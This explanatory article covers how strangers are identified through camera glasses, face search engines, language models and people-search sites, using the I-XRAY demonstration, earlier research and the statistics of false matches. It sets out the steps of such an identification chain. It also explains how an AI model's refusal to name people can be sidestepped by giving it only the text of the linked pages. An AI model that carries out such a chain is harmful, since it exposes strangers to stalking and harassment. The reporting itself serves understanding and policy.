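# Identifying Strangers with Smart Glasses, Face Search and AI Agents

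## Naming a stranger from a photograph: the steps and the terms

Naming a stranger from a photograph means using the picture to find the person's name, and often then a home address or phone number. Police investigators have long attempted this by running face recognition software on mugshot databases. Private individuals can now try something similar with consumer products: a phone or a pair of camera glasses, a website that searches by face, an AI model that reads web pages, and a site that sells addresses. An identification chain is a sequence of tools like this that leads from a picture to a name and personal details.

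An AI assistant used in such a chain may decline to say who is in a photograph. The assistant is a vision-language model (an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text) that a company offers to the public, with rules for how it behaves. In a worked example from *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026), the model declined a request to identify the real person in a picture of someone in costume and give personal information about them. It offered to discuss the picture's cultural or historical context instead. *MultiPriv* (2025), a benchmark of how vision-language models handle information about individuals, found consistently high refusal rates for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, especially on re-identification tasks, and intermediate rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

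Yet a system that contains the same kind of model can produce the name. In 2024, two Harvard students built I-XRAY, an identification chain based around Meta's camera glasses. It included a "ChatGPT-like tool" that suggested who a person was, according to The Star's *Two students created face recognition glasses. It wasn’t hard*, a reprint of a New York Times report. The tool worked from web pages on which a face search engine had already found the person, so it did not have to recognise anybody.

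If refusals by AI assistants cannot control the chain of steps used to identify a stranger, or can control it only partly, the burden shifts to the makers of the glasses, the operators of face search engines, the data brokers who trade in addresses, and the legislators who set limits for all of them.

### The four steps

Published accounts of I-XRAY suggest a division into four steps, which also fits chains built from other products.

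| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The scene in front of a camera | A picture with a face in it |
| Face search | The face | Links to web pages that seem to show the same face |
| Reading | The contents of those pages | A name, perhaps an occupation |
| Lookup | The name | A home address, a phone number, the names of relatives |

For the capture step, a modest camera can be good enough if it is close to its subject. Face recognition programs first shrink each face to a small square, typically between 112 and 256 pixels on a side, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. A phone picture may measure 3,000 by 4,000 pixels, but fine detail such as skin pores is gone by the time the comparison starts. Blur, shadow and a steep angle do more harm than the loss of this detail.

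A face search engine such as PimEyes takes a face and returns web pages rather than a name. A page might be a staff directory with one portrait and one caption, or a photograph of forty people at a conference with the names in no obvious order. Somebody has to work out from these pages which name belongs to the face. *I-XRAY*, by Nguyen and Ardayfio, credits large language models with automating this step, since a model can connect names across articles and infer a person's identity from the text. This is the builders' own account of what was new in their project, and they published no measurements with it.

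In the lookup step, a people-search site takes a name and sells or shows the addresses, phone numbers and relatives it lists under that name. This step needs no AI or picture. The site cannot check whether the name belongs to the person in the photograph, so if the reading step yields the wrong name, lookup can return somebody else's real address.

Once the face search engine has returned its links, the remaining steps can use text alone, and a model that reads the linked pages may never receive the original photograph. A rule against naming people in pictures is much harder to apply at that point than in a conversation that opens with a photograph and the question "who is this?"

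Doxxing (or doxing), a word that often comes up in discussions of this technology, usually means publishing someone's private details, typically a home address, without their consent. Android Authority's *Meta could soon bring facial recognition to its smart glasses* (2026) uses the word more loosely when it calls camera glasses a potential "doxing tool" because I-XRAY could find names, phone numbers and home addresses. The difference matters a little because an identification chain gives the details to one user, who may publish them, go to the address, or do nothing.

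### Finding a face, matching a face, matching a picture

Four techniques with similar names do quite different things here.

Face detection finds a face in an image without identifying the person. Many phones use it to decide where to focus. Face recognition decides whose face it is by comparing it with stored faces. The software compares face embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from each face so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists.

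In the mid-1960s, Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues at the company Panoramic Research had people mark landmarks on photographs by hand. A computer then compared the faces using 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth, so each face was represented by 20 numbers. Modern systems also turn a face into a list of numbers, but a neural network computes them from the pixels, and no engineer decides what each one should measure. Developers train the network on labelled photographs, ideally thousands of varied pictures for each of millions of people, according to the National Academies. Training makes the lists for one person more similar, even when light, age and expression change, and makes the lists for different people less similar.

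Comparing two faces is then simple arithmetic. One common measure treats the two lists, *a* and *b*, as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products, and |*a*| is the length of the arrow. If each face had two numbers instead of hundreds or thousands, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. A high score suggests that the photographs show the same person, and a low score suggests different people, though a poor photograph can also produce a low score. The score is not a probability, and deciding how high it must be to trust a match is a separate problem with its own error rates.

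News reports often call an embedding a faceprint. The National Academies advise against the word because a fingerprint is an image, while an embedding is derived from an image. They also warn against thinking of embeddings as anonymous codes, since software can, with some difficulty, turn one back into a picture that somewhat resembles the original face.

The gallery is the stored set of embeddings that software compares a new face against. A phone that unlocks for its owner makes a one-to-one comparison. Identifying an unknown person takes a one-to-many search, in which the software scores the new face against the gallery and ranks the closest entries. One accurate algorithm searched 12 million entries in a few tens of milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

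A gallery entry is useful because of the information attached to it, which may be a name, a place or a web address. A search of driver's licence photographs can return a name directly. PimEyes entries have links attached, so an identification chain built on PimEyes also has to read the linked pages to find a name.

Galleries can also be small and private. In June 2026, *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline* (Buchodi, 2026) described a test of software that lay unused in the phone app for Meta's glasses. Given a test photograph, the software detected a face, turned it into 2,048 numbers and searched an index on the phone. When it found a match, it displayed a notification that it had recognised a person. The researcher, Buchodi, had to trigger the process by hand and found no sign that it was active for ordinary users. Meta called the feature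 exploratory and removed most of its components a day after WIRED first reported on it, according to Biometric Update's *Meta smart glasses patent reignites facial recognition debate*. Software like this can name only people whose faces are in its gallery, so it cannot identify a stranger if the gallery contains only friends.

Reverse image search compares whole pictures rather than faces. TinEye, for example, computes a compact signature for a picture and looks for matches in an index that it builds by crawling the web. It can find a copy that someone has cropped, recoloured or resized, but TinEye says it cannot find different images of the same person. It is therefore of little use for naming a stranger who has just been photographed on the street, because the new photograph has no copies online. A face search engine compares faces, so it can connect the new photograph with an old one in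 which the person has different clothes, a different background and perhaps a different haircut. PimEyes is the best known of these engines. For *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more*, Silverman (2025) sent questions to nine web-based face search services.

Some reverse image search tools find more than copies of a picture, so the boundary is less clear in practice. The tool in *OpenSearch-VL* (2026), a research system that answers questions about pictures, returns similar-looking images, captions and the names of things it has recognised. That may well be enough to name a much-photographed celebrity, but it is less likely to work for a private person with three photographs on the web.

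### Names from memory and names from tools

A system that includes a vision-language model can get a person's name in two ways. The model may have learned it in training, from captioned photographs and text about the person, or a tool may have just supplied it for the model to pass on.

A model can name a person from what it has learned about a famous photograph, even when the person's face has been replaced. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a well-known picture of John F. Kennedy, edited to give him a synthetic face. One model correctly answered that the new face was not Kennedy's when shown it alone, but when shown the whole photograph, it inferred Kennedy from the scene and judged the picture authentic. It had no search tool, so the name must have come from what it had learned about that photograph. On a set of 132 such edits, six of the 36 models tested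 named the original public figure at least half the time when asked who was in the picture, and the highest rate was 72.7%.

This is recognition of a well-known image as much as of a face, but models can also work from faces. Bao and colleagues used a named person in their edits only if Kimi-K3, one of the models in the study, could identify that person from a portrait without any surrounding scene. But everyone in the benchmark was a public figure, so the results are not evidence that models know the faces of ordinary people. Identification from memory is also unreliable. In *Contrastive Privacy* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed at the people in an obscured picture and gave different names when asked again.

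Identification through a tool works quite differently. *SimpleSearch-VL* (Dai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about pictures by searching the web. Given a composite news image, the system cropped the left half and ran a reverse image search on the crop. The search returned thumbnails with page titles, which pointed to the television journalist Don Lemon. The system compared the thumbnails with the crop and opened supporting pages before answering. The model decided to search and checked that the results fitted, but the name came from the web pages.

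A system can skip even that check. The reverse image search tool in *Neos* (2026), another research system, gives the model text about the matches and references to candidate images, but not the images themselves. A model that relies on that text alone can repeat a name without comparing two faces.

The tool route poses the greater risk to strangers. A model is more likely to identify someone from memory if their pictures circulated widely before it was trained, which is unlikely for a commuter at a train station. A search engine needs only one usable photograph on a page that leads to a name.

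### Assistants, agents and refusals

A model searches the web by making tool calls. A tool call is a short structured request that specifies a tool and its input. Ordinary software outside the model runs the tool and returns the result to the model. In the Don Lemon example, the image search was one tool call and each visit to a web page was another.

An agent is a model that chooses and calls tools in a loop until it judges a task done. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that no definition is widely accepted and lists traits that people usually have in mind, including long-term planning and acting with little human mediation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also stresses multi-step tasks and little or no human oversight. The narrower definition in the first sentence is enough here because it isolates the relevant change. Instead of fixing the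 order of the tools in advance, a programmer can leave the model to decide whether a question about a picture calls for an image search. A product can be both an assistant and an agent if the company that offers it gives it tools.

In a refusal, a model declines a request because of its training or because of instructions added by the company running it. Companies have different rules on faces. They can also add filters that block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user.

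All of this assumes that the company is still running the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that determine its behaviour), run it without its maker's supervision, and modify it, including any refusals it was trained to give. A company can tighten the rules of its own assistant overnight, but it can't impose them on a copy running on somebody else's computer.

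## The 2024 Harvard demonstration with Meta glasses

At the end of September 2024, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio posted a video on X of their side project, I-XRAY. In it, they wore Meta's camera glasses, walked up to strangers and seemed to know who they were. Both were 21 and studying engineering at Harvard. They had met in a campus workshop as first-year students and had already built other things together, including a flamethrower. Henkel and Kremer put the price of the glasses at a few hundred dollars in *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?*, an article for the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson. The students already had a pair, having co-founded the university's virtual reality club.

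### An encounter at Harvard Square

Kashif Hoda, one of two strangers in the video, later described the encounter to the New York Times. He was waiting for a train near Harvard Square when Nguyen asked him for directions. Hoda noticed the thick frames of Nguyen's glasses but missed the small white light that showed they were recording. A few minutes later, as the train pulled in, Nguyen came back and asked whether he was the person who worked on issues facing Muslims in India. Hoda was shocked. He worked in biotechnology, but he had once been a journalist and had written about marginalised communities in India. Nguyen said he had read the work, and they shook hands. About a month later, a friend texted Hoda that he was in a viral video.

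According to the students, the glasses stream video to Instagram as a live broadcast, and a computer program takes screenshots of the broadcast and runs face detection on them. When the program finds a face, it uploads the picture to PimEyes, and a large language model reads the pages PimEyes returns and suggests a name. In *These Smart Glasses Know Who You Are, and Much More*, a clip from the American public television series NOVA, one of the students says that the model "guesses" who the person might be.

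The name then goes to FastPeopleSearch, a people-search site. Nguyen also mentions voter registration databases in the video's narration, quoted in Biometric Update's *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have ‘irreversible consequences’*. Engadget's *Students used Meta's smart glasses to automatically dox strangers via Instagram streams* lists partial Social Security numbers among the possible results. All of the information appears in a phone app, so the wearer has to look at the phone to read it.

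It is unclear how much of this the system found about Hoda. Nguyen's question suggests that it had found his journalism. In NOVA's clip, Nguyen also seems to ask him to confirm a name, which the programme bleeps out, and Hoda says yes. But his name appeared as "Vishit" in the captions on the students' video, which The Star attributes to a transcription error. The accounts don't specify whether the system found his address. He was probably easier to identify than most people, because journalists tend to have pages online with their name and sometimes their photograph. Hoda said he would have agreed to be in the video if the students had asked, and he thought the demonstration was important.

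### Ninety seconds, one person in three

The students coded the system in four days and spent most of their time making the video. They told the New York Times that an identification took a minute and a half and that the system worked on about a third of the people they tested. NOVA also gives about 90 seconds, while *Are face-scanning smart glasses a problem or prophecy?*, from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service, Context, gives just under two minutes. These figures all seem to come from the students, and none of these outlets describes a test of its own.

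The wearer has to keep a stranger talking during the ninety-second wait or find the person again, which may be why Nguyen asked for directions and then came back. At a success rate of one in three, it takes six attempts on average to get two successes. The video leaves out the failures and, as The Star points out, makes the system appear to work instantly and on everybody.

Even "about a third" is hard to interpret, because the students never published how many people they tried to identify. If they identified three people out of nine, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be about 12% to 65% (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples). If they identified 30 out of 90, it would be about 24% to 44%.

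They didn't publish the test conditions either, such as the light, the distance or how long each person faced the camera. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab, which hosted a talk with the pair, says they tested I-XRAY around campus. Harvard students may well have more captioned photographs online than most people their age, in which case the system would do worse on an ordinary street.

*I-XRAY*, the document that Nguyen and Ardayfio published with the video, gives no error rate. The most important missing number is how often the system returned a wrong name. In the unsuccessful two-thirds of cases, it may have returned nothing, which is fairly harmless, or it may have returned someone else's name and address. It is also unclear whether the students counted a correct name alone as a success or required a correct address too.

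The students told Context that recognition would take ten seconds if they controlled every part of the system, including the camera feed and a database of information, as a company like Meta could. They considered ChatGPT inefficient for the job and thought a fine-tuned model or specialised tools would speed it up. According to NOVA, they used the free versions of the databases and could have had results in a few seconds with unlimited access.

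Both estimates are plausible, but they are informed guesses, since neither comes with a breakdown of the ninety seconds. Searching even a large gallery takes well under a second, so most of the wait probably came from relaying video through Instagram, uploading pictures to a website and reading the results. Removing those delays wouldn't help identify a person who has no captioned photograph online. The operator would need a better gallery, which a large social media company might have.

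### A forerunner from 2011

The Star counts the language model and the Meta glasses as the project's main novelties. The glasses mattered because they looked ordinary. A stranger would probably ask why someone was holding up a phone to photograph their face, but Hoda saw only a young man in nerdy frames.

Face search engines and people-search sites already existed, and so did the idea of linking them. Alessandro Acquisti, Ralph Gross and Fred Stutzman had presented a similar chain at the Black Hat security conference in 2011. Their 2014 paper, *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality*, gives the full design and results of their experiments, including one in which they tried to identify people on a college campus.

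They first built a gallery of 262,130 images from 27,371 profiles, which they found by following friend connections from one profile in the college's Facebook network. A face detector found 353,234 faces in the images. Then, on two weekdays in the autumn term, they invited people walking through the foyer of a campus building to take part. Each of the 93 volunteers sat in front of a laptop while a 1.4-megapixel webcam took three pictures, one from the front and two with the head slightly tilted. The volunteer filled in a survey on a second laptop while commercial face recognition software compared the pictures with the gallery.

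The software produced a ranked list of the ten closest images for each volunteer. Three graders reviewed the lists independently, and the researchers counted a success only when all three agreed on a match. By that standard, the software found 29 volunteers (31.18%), taking an average of 2.9 seconds per person. The volunteers also reviewed matches during the survey, and 33.3% recognised their own face, although this test used a smaller gallery.

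About 65% of the volunteers were sure that they belonged to the college's Facebook network, 10% said they didn't, and most of the rest were unsure. Because some weren't in the network, the researchers estimated that they could have identified at most about 89% of the volunteers. They identified roughly 35% of that group. One volunteer told them beforehand that his privacy settings would stop them, but they found him in a photograph that a friend had uploaded.

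The success rate of about a third is close to the one reported for I-XRAY, but this is probably a coincidence. Acquisti and his colleagues had willing subjects who faced the camera in good light, and they searched photographs from a single college. They warn that frontal pictures would be harder to get on the street and that false matches would increase as the gallery grew. I-XRAY worked from a live video stream and searched the open web, which is much harder. But we know how many people took part in the campus experiment and what counted as a match. The 95% interval for its result is about 23% to 41%, and no one can calculate one for I-XRAY.

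Acquisti and colleagues also built a demonstration iPhone app that sent a picture of a face to a server, which picked the closest match among photographs from Facebook and took the name from that profile. A script then looked up the name on people-search sites and inferred a date of birth and previous places of residence. The app used these to predict the person's Social Security number, and displayed the name and number over the face on the screen.

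In a follow-up survey of 18 people from the campus experiment, the researchers predicted the first five digits correctly for only three people with two attempts, and for five with four attempts. That was still far better than chance, which would give 0.0028% with two attempts. When people shared a name, the app used a crude rule, choosing a record from the state the phone was in. I-XRAY must have faced the same problem, but Nguyen and Ardayfio don't explain how it chose between records.

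So a phone could run a version of the whole chain in 2011 without a language model, because the researchers had built a gallery in which every face came with a profile, and usually a name. The system had no text to interpret, but it could identify only people whose profiles the researchers had downloaded.

I-XRAY instead used PimEyes, which covers far more people but doesn't supply their names. A language model read the web pages PimEyes found to work out the person's name, so a large, unlabelled collection of photographs could be used in much the same way as a small, labelled one.

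The glasses had predecessors. Acquisti and colleagues note that developers at a 2013 hackathon wrote a face recognition app for Google Glass called MedRef, and that Google banned such apps from its Glass marketplace. In 2014, a commercial app called NameTag matched faces to online profiles, including some from dating sites. According to Context, the face recognition company Clearview AI worked with the US Air Force in 2022 on similar glasses for border points. Acquisti and colleagues had also predicted that cheap cameras in glasses might make it possible to identify people without their cooperation.

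### Klöpping's test in the Netherlands

Within two months of the Harvard video, the Dutch technology journalist Alexander Klöpping tried something similar for an item about AI on the television programme Eva. In the Zuidas, a business district in Amsterdam, he wore camera glasses and asked passers-by harmless questions. *Are We Ready For This?* (Mukesh, 2024) quotes him as saying that a few seconds of video from a chat about public transport were enough to look up a person's name and employer. In the clip, people confirm who they are and look surprised. The search window resembles PimEyes.

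Mukesh's article is dated 22 November 2024, so the clip was online by then, but the article gives no broadcast date. Mukesh also warns that the scenes could have been staged and that nobody had independently verified them.

Later retellings made the test sound newer and more automatic than it was. More than a year after the test, Woodward (2025), in *AI glasses spark “RIP privacy” alarm in the Netherlands*, called it recent and wrote that personal information appeared before Klöpping's eyes within seconds. In August 2026, a widely followed X account reposted the clip and claimed that a journalist had "just tested" glasses that identify strangers instantly.

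The Latvian news site PRESS.LV described a slower process when it covered that post. It said that the glasses only captured the face, without displaying a profile, and that Klöpping's team then ran the photo search through outside services and looked through public information. After some time, he could address the person by name. PRESS.LV published this almost two years after the event and doesn't give a source. Its version still fits Klöpping's own words, since a few seconds of video can be enough to look somebody up even if the search takes much longer.

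It is therefore uncertain how much of the work people did and how much software did. If PRESS.LV is right, Klöpping's test is evidence that a team using the tools can identify some strangers in another country, but it is not a second demonstration of I-XRAY's automation. The test also doesn't show how reliable the tools are, because neither Klöpping's statement nor the retellings give the number of people he approached without success.

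### The dispute over publishing

Nguyen and Ardayfio said from the start that they would not release their code. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*, the first press report on the project, included that commitment. Investors later offered to fund further development, but Ardayfio said the pair did not want to commercialise the project.

The director of PimEyes, Giorgi Gobronidze, thought the students had done harm anyway. He told Biometric Update that they had "unintentionally provided a blueprint for malicious individuals". His company banned accounts linked to the project. Ardayfio responded in the interview with Henkel and Kremer that the people who now know such technology exists outnumber those who might misuse it by several orders of magnitude. He estimated that tens of millions of people had become aware of it, and the video had over 20 million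 views.

The charge that the students provided a blueprint has some merit. Their document says that it will not list the technologies involved, for reasons of public security and privacy, but it names both PimEyes and FastPeopleSearch because it also explains how to opt out of them. Together with the interviews, it gives a programmer the order of the steps and the kind of tool for each one. Nguyen himself said that the tools were all there and that "we just had the idea to combine them". If only the idea had been missing, withholding the code protected little. Two students had written it in four days, and another competent programmer could presumably do the same. Withholding it probably made more difference to people who can't program.

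The charge is weaker if it means that the students added much danger. Acquisti and his colleagues had described a similar chain of steps in print ten years earlier. Anyone trying to identify one person could already upload a photograph to PimEyes and read the results by hand. Henkel and Kremer mention reports that people had used the site to stalk women and girls. Automation matters more for identifying many strangers, or for identifying someone during a conversation.

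Gobronidze's other remarks are also hard to reconcile with his complaint. He said the students could have built the system without PimEyes, because more accurate tools exist. He was also reassured that large-scale use would require a direct software connection to PimEyes, which the company does not allow. I-XRAY worked without one, at least at the scale of a demonstration.

A different problem with Ardayfio's argument is that it compares numbers of people rather than amounts of harm and protection. Three orders of magnitude below 20 million is still 20,000 potential abusers, each of whom could look up many victims. A viewer who learns about PimEyes and does nothing is no safer than before. If one viewer in a thousand removed their details, that would also be 20,000 people, but each removal would protect only one person. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the balance of harm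 and protection depends heavily on what people did after watching. The students published no count of removals, and they added a note to their document that some users had been unable to remove themselves from FastPeopleSearch.

Nguyen also hoped that the project would push the government to change its policy on public databases, which would protect people who never saw the video. Public awareness could help bring about that change, because it is hard to build pressure around a service that few people have heard of. Nguyen said that almost nobody the students spoke to beforehand had known what PimEyes was, or how easily a name leads to a home address.

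The pair seem to have arrived at this justification along the way. Futurism reports that some of their peers pointed out the risks of stalking and harassment, and the students took a month to decide whether to post the video. Developing the argument along the way doesn't make it wrong, and the month of deliberation suggests that they took the risks seriously. Ardayfio told Context that people would "definitely" try to recreate the system, and that some might use it for bad purposes.

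The students probably taught most would-be abusers little they could not have worked out themselves, while many viewers learned something they had no reason to suspect. There is little evidence that this made people safer.

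## How a face search engine finds a stranger's other photographs

When the Harvard students photographed a stranger, the new picture was not online, but PimEyes could still find older photographs of the same person by comparing the face with those in pictures it had already collected from the web. Acquisti and colleagues had done much the same with photographs from one college. By its own count, PimEyes has a gallery almost 40,000 times as large, so it can find people far beyond a single campus, but the larger gallery also makes it easier to mistake one person for another.

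### From a web page to a search result

A face search engine builds its index before anyone uploads a photograph. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, downloads the pictures it finds. Face detection software then locates every face, so one group photograph can produce forty entries. The software crops and straightens each face and passes it to a neural network, which converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. One such network, ArcFace, produces 512 numbers for each face, according to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023). The engine stores each embedding with the address of the page where the picture appeared.

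At four bytes per number, an embedding of that length takes up about two kilobytes, so a billion of them would need about two terabytes, roughly the capacity of an ordinary external hard drive. Storing the index is probably easier than crawling the web to build it.

A search repeats these steps on the uploaded photograph, finding the face and computing its embedding, then measures how similar that embedding is to the stored ones. With ArcFace, the measure is cosine similarity. If the engine has scaled every embedding to length 1, each score is a sum of 512 products, so comparing a face with a billion others takes 512 billion multiplications. Large search systems usually avoid most of them by grouping similar embeddings in advance and searching only the most promising groups, which is much faster but occasionally misses an entry. The engine then sorts the entries by score and shows the closest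 faces with links to their pages. PimEyes advertises results in under five seconds.

### Why reverse image search fails on a new photograph

Reverse image search finds copies of a picture, so it works well if somebody has taken the picture from the web, such as a model's portrait used on a fake dating profile. It doesn't help with a photograph taken a minute ago on a station platform, because there are no copies online.

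Tools that also return similar-looking pictures don't help much either. The coat, the platform and the light account for most of what the photograph shows, so the results may well be other people in dark coats on other platforms. A face embedding should barely change when the clothes, background or lighting do.

Companies in this market sometimes blur or exaggerate the difference between face search and reverse image search. PimEyes advertises itself as both. Aneta Grochowska, director of a newer rival, claims in *Eyematch.ai Launches Facial Recognition Search Platform* (2026) that traditional tools "look only for exact image copies". Some of them also find edited copies and similar scenes, but she is right that they rarely connect two separate photographs of an ordinary person.

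### What the threshold decides

The operator of a face recognition system has to choose a threshold, the similarity score at which the software reports a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

*Face Recognition*, a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows how a threshold changes the results of a single search (Grother, 2026). The eight closest faces score 3.142, 2.998, 1.626 and so on down to 0.016. With a threshold of 3.0, the software returns only the first face. With no threshold, it returns all eight, and a person has to decide whether any of them is right. Police investigators often work from a list like this, but an automatic gate can't because nobody is there to check it.

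Scores from different algorithms are not comparable. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from the company Idemia scored the pair at 6,803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored it at 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people would score that high. A 2014 algorithm scored the pair at 2,521, far higher than Paravision's score, but 48% of comparisons between different people would have reached 2,521, so the score was worthless as evidence of a match.

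The false match rate is therefore more informative than the score. It is the percentage of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. Operators can measure it by comparing many pairs of photographs that they know show different people.

### False matches in a gallery of a billion

A false match rate that sounds tiny can be far too high for a large gallery. If the gallery has *N* faces, none of them belonging to the person in the photograph, then

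expected false matches = *N* × false match rate

The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − false match rate)^*N*, if the *N* comparisons are independent. When the expected number of false matches is much smaller than one, it almost equals this chance.

| Search | Faces in gallery | False match rate | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone | 1 | 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 1 in a million |
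| Checking a casino visitor against a list of cheats | 500 | 1 in a million | 0.0005 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Web search (illustration) | 1 billion | 1 in a million | 1,000 | Practically certain |
| Web search (illustration) | 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 | 63% |

Apple claims a false match rate of one in a million for Face ID, which is good enough for a phone. In a gallery of a billion faces, the same rate would give about a thousand wrong faces for every search. Grother describes the same problem on a smaller scale, in a casino with 10,000 visitors a day. The casino should expect five false alarms a day, even though each visitor has only a small chance of causing one.

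Even if the false match rate were one in a billion comparisons, a search for somebody who isn't in the gallery would usually produce a false match. To reduce that chance to one in a thousand, the rate would have to be one in a trillion. The operator could reach that rate by raising the match threshold, but would also lose true matches, especially from poor photographs.

The formula slightly oversimplifies the problem. Grother notes that some algorithms produce false matches at a roughly constant rate as the gallery grows. Identical twins, however, make false matches harder to avoid, because their faces are so similar that a higher threshold may not separate them. About 0.7% of people in the US are identical twins.

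A thousand false matches also do less damage if they rank below the correct ones. If the gallery has twenty photographs of the right person and all of them score higher than every lookalike, the user will see those twenty first and may never scroll down to the mistakes. But if the person isn't in the gallery, every result is a mistake, including the first.

### NIST's tests and ordinary photographs

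NIST tests submitted algorithms on photographs their developers have not seen. It reports two kinds of error for one-to-many searches. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return somebody. The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them. NIST fixes the false positive rate at 0.003, or three searches in a thousand, and compares the algorithms' miss rates at that setting, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*.

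The best algorithms miss very few people under these conditions. In 2023, Idemia's algorithm matched 99.88% of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots, missing about 12 in 10,000 searches, as Biometric Update reported in *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in the latest mugshot tests, again with a gallery of 12 million people. It also claimed to have cut its errors by more than 40% since 2025 on a test with visa and border photographs. This is a vendor's account of NIST's results, and the number of remaining errors can't be calculated from the percentage reduction alone.

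The figures also give a rough estimate for larger galleries. A false positive rate of 0.003 in a gallery of 12 million faces is about one false match per four billion comparisons. If false matches increased in proportion to gallery size, the same threshold would produce an average of 0.25 false matches per search of a billion faces and 2.5 per search of ten billion. So even one of the best algorithms, working with good photographs, would need a stricter threshold to search the web.

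Most photographs taken on the street are not as good as the portraits used to test face recognition. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, describes the 2019 edition of the test, in which the main dataset had 26.6 million "reasonably well-controlled" portraits of 12.3 million people. A person who sits for a mugshot or a visa photograph looks at the camera, in decent light and at a suitable distance, while somebody passing a pair of camera glasses may be looking elsewhere.

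A turned head causes more misses and also more false matches. Grother shows that very low resolution can also cause false matches, with a face only 32 by 24 pixels scoring high against a different person. A search with a bad photograph can therefore return the wrong person instead of no result. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first, but with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one.

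Algorithms have become much better with difficult pictures. In 2020, one leading algorithm still missed 39% of people photographed from the side at a false positive rate of 0.001, according to Paravision's *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment*. For his 2026 presentation, Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched the gallery with ten algorithms. Several later photographs, including one from 2014 in full profile, returned the portrait in first place with a high score. A few others were harder to match, and one did not return the portrait in the first 50 results.

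This demonstration used one man's photographs, so it doesn't give a success rate for photographs taken on the street. It does suggest that an awkward angle is no longer much protection against the best algorithms. Grother writes that face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and good, the person is in the database, the stored photograph isn't too old, and the new one is unaltered and of reasonable quality. But he adds caveats about twins and covered faces, and a street photograph can easily fail to meet one of his conditions.

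Aging makes people who were photographed as teenagers especially hard to recognize. In a test with a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs, one algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when their stored photograph was from their early teens and the new one was taken ten years later. Recognition worked best for people between 30 and 60.

A web gallery has one advantage over NIST's portraits: it may hold dozens of photographs of one person, and the new picture needs to closely resemble only one of them. Someone who has appeared on a company website every year since 2010 is probably easier to find than someone with a single school photograph, even if the street pictures of both people are equally blurred.

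### PimEyes and its rivals

PimEyes claims to search more than ten billion images. Its index covered about 900 million in 2022, according to TRT World's *How a scarily accurate face recognition tool can cause privacy concerns*. If both figures measure the same thing, the index has grown more than tenfold in about four years. The number of people in it can't be inferred from the number of images, since an image can show several people or someone who already appears in others.

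In 2022, the face search engine PimEyes found images in news articles and on wedding photographers' pages, review sites, blogs and pornography sites, according to The New York Times' *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate* (2022). It didn't include results from social media. PimEyes showed users a grid of similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared.

The service still works essentially this way, according to *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, an October 2026 article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. In Germany, a subscription costs €32.90 a month and allows up to 75 searches a day. PimEyes also sells a plan with 125 daily searches and another with no limit. It presents the service as a way for people to find their own pictures, but few people would need that many searches for this purpose. The company also names lawyers, private investigators and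 security teams as customers for high-volume searches.

Like PimEyes, Eyematch.ai returns links to source pages rather than names, and says it makes no "automated identity statements". A link to a staff page can identify someone almost as quickly as a name would, so this distinction matters more to how the system works than to the person in the photograph.

Some rivals search places that PimEyes left out. FaceCheck.ID says it searches social media, news, blogs, videos, mugshots, and pages about sex offenders and scammers. It sells credits for searches and offers an interface that lets other software run them. Gobronidze's assurance that PimEyes allows no such connection therefore doesn't apply to every face search engine.

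FaceSearch lists the same types of source. It offers two free searches and paid plans from $5 a week to $50 a month. Lenso.ai starts at $19.99 a month, according to Geekflare's *Top 13 Face Recognition Search Engines in 2026*.

Information about these companies can be hard to find. Silverman, reporting for Indicator, a publication for online investigators, sent nine services a questionnaire. Only PimEyes, Lenso.ai and ProFaceFinder answered it, though Faceagle replied by email.

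### The accuracy of public face search engines

PimEyes gives its accuracy as 99.5% in one place on its home page and 98% in another, without explaining what either figure measures. The 98% could, for example, mean that 98% of the photographs in the results show the right person, or that PimEyes finds 98% of all existing photographs of that person. An engine could do well on the first measure and badly on the second by returning only the two or three matches it scores highest.

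After the Harvard demonstration, Gobronidze told Biometric Update that biometric face recognition engines are 20 to 35 percent more accurate than PimEyes, which he said performs "photographic analysis" instead. He did not name an engine or a test. His claim is hard to reconcile with the home page. If PimEyes were right 98% of the time, a perfect engine would be only about 2% more accurate. An engine could be 20% more accurate only if PimEyes were right at most 83% of the time. The service may have improved in the two years between the claims, or the company may be measuring different things.

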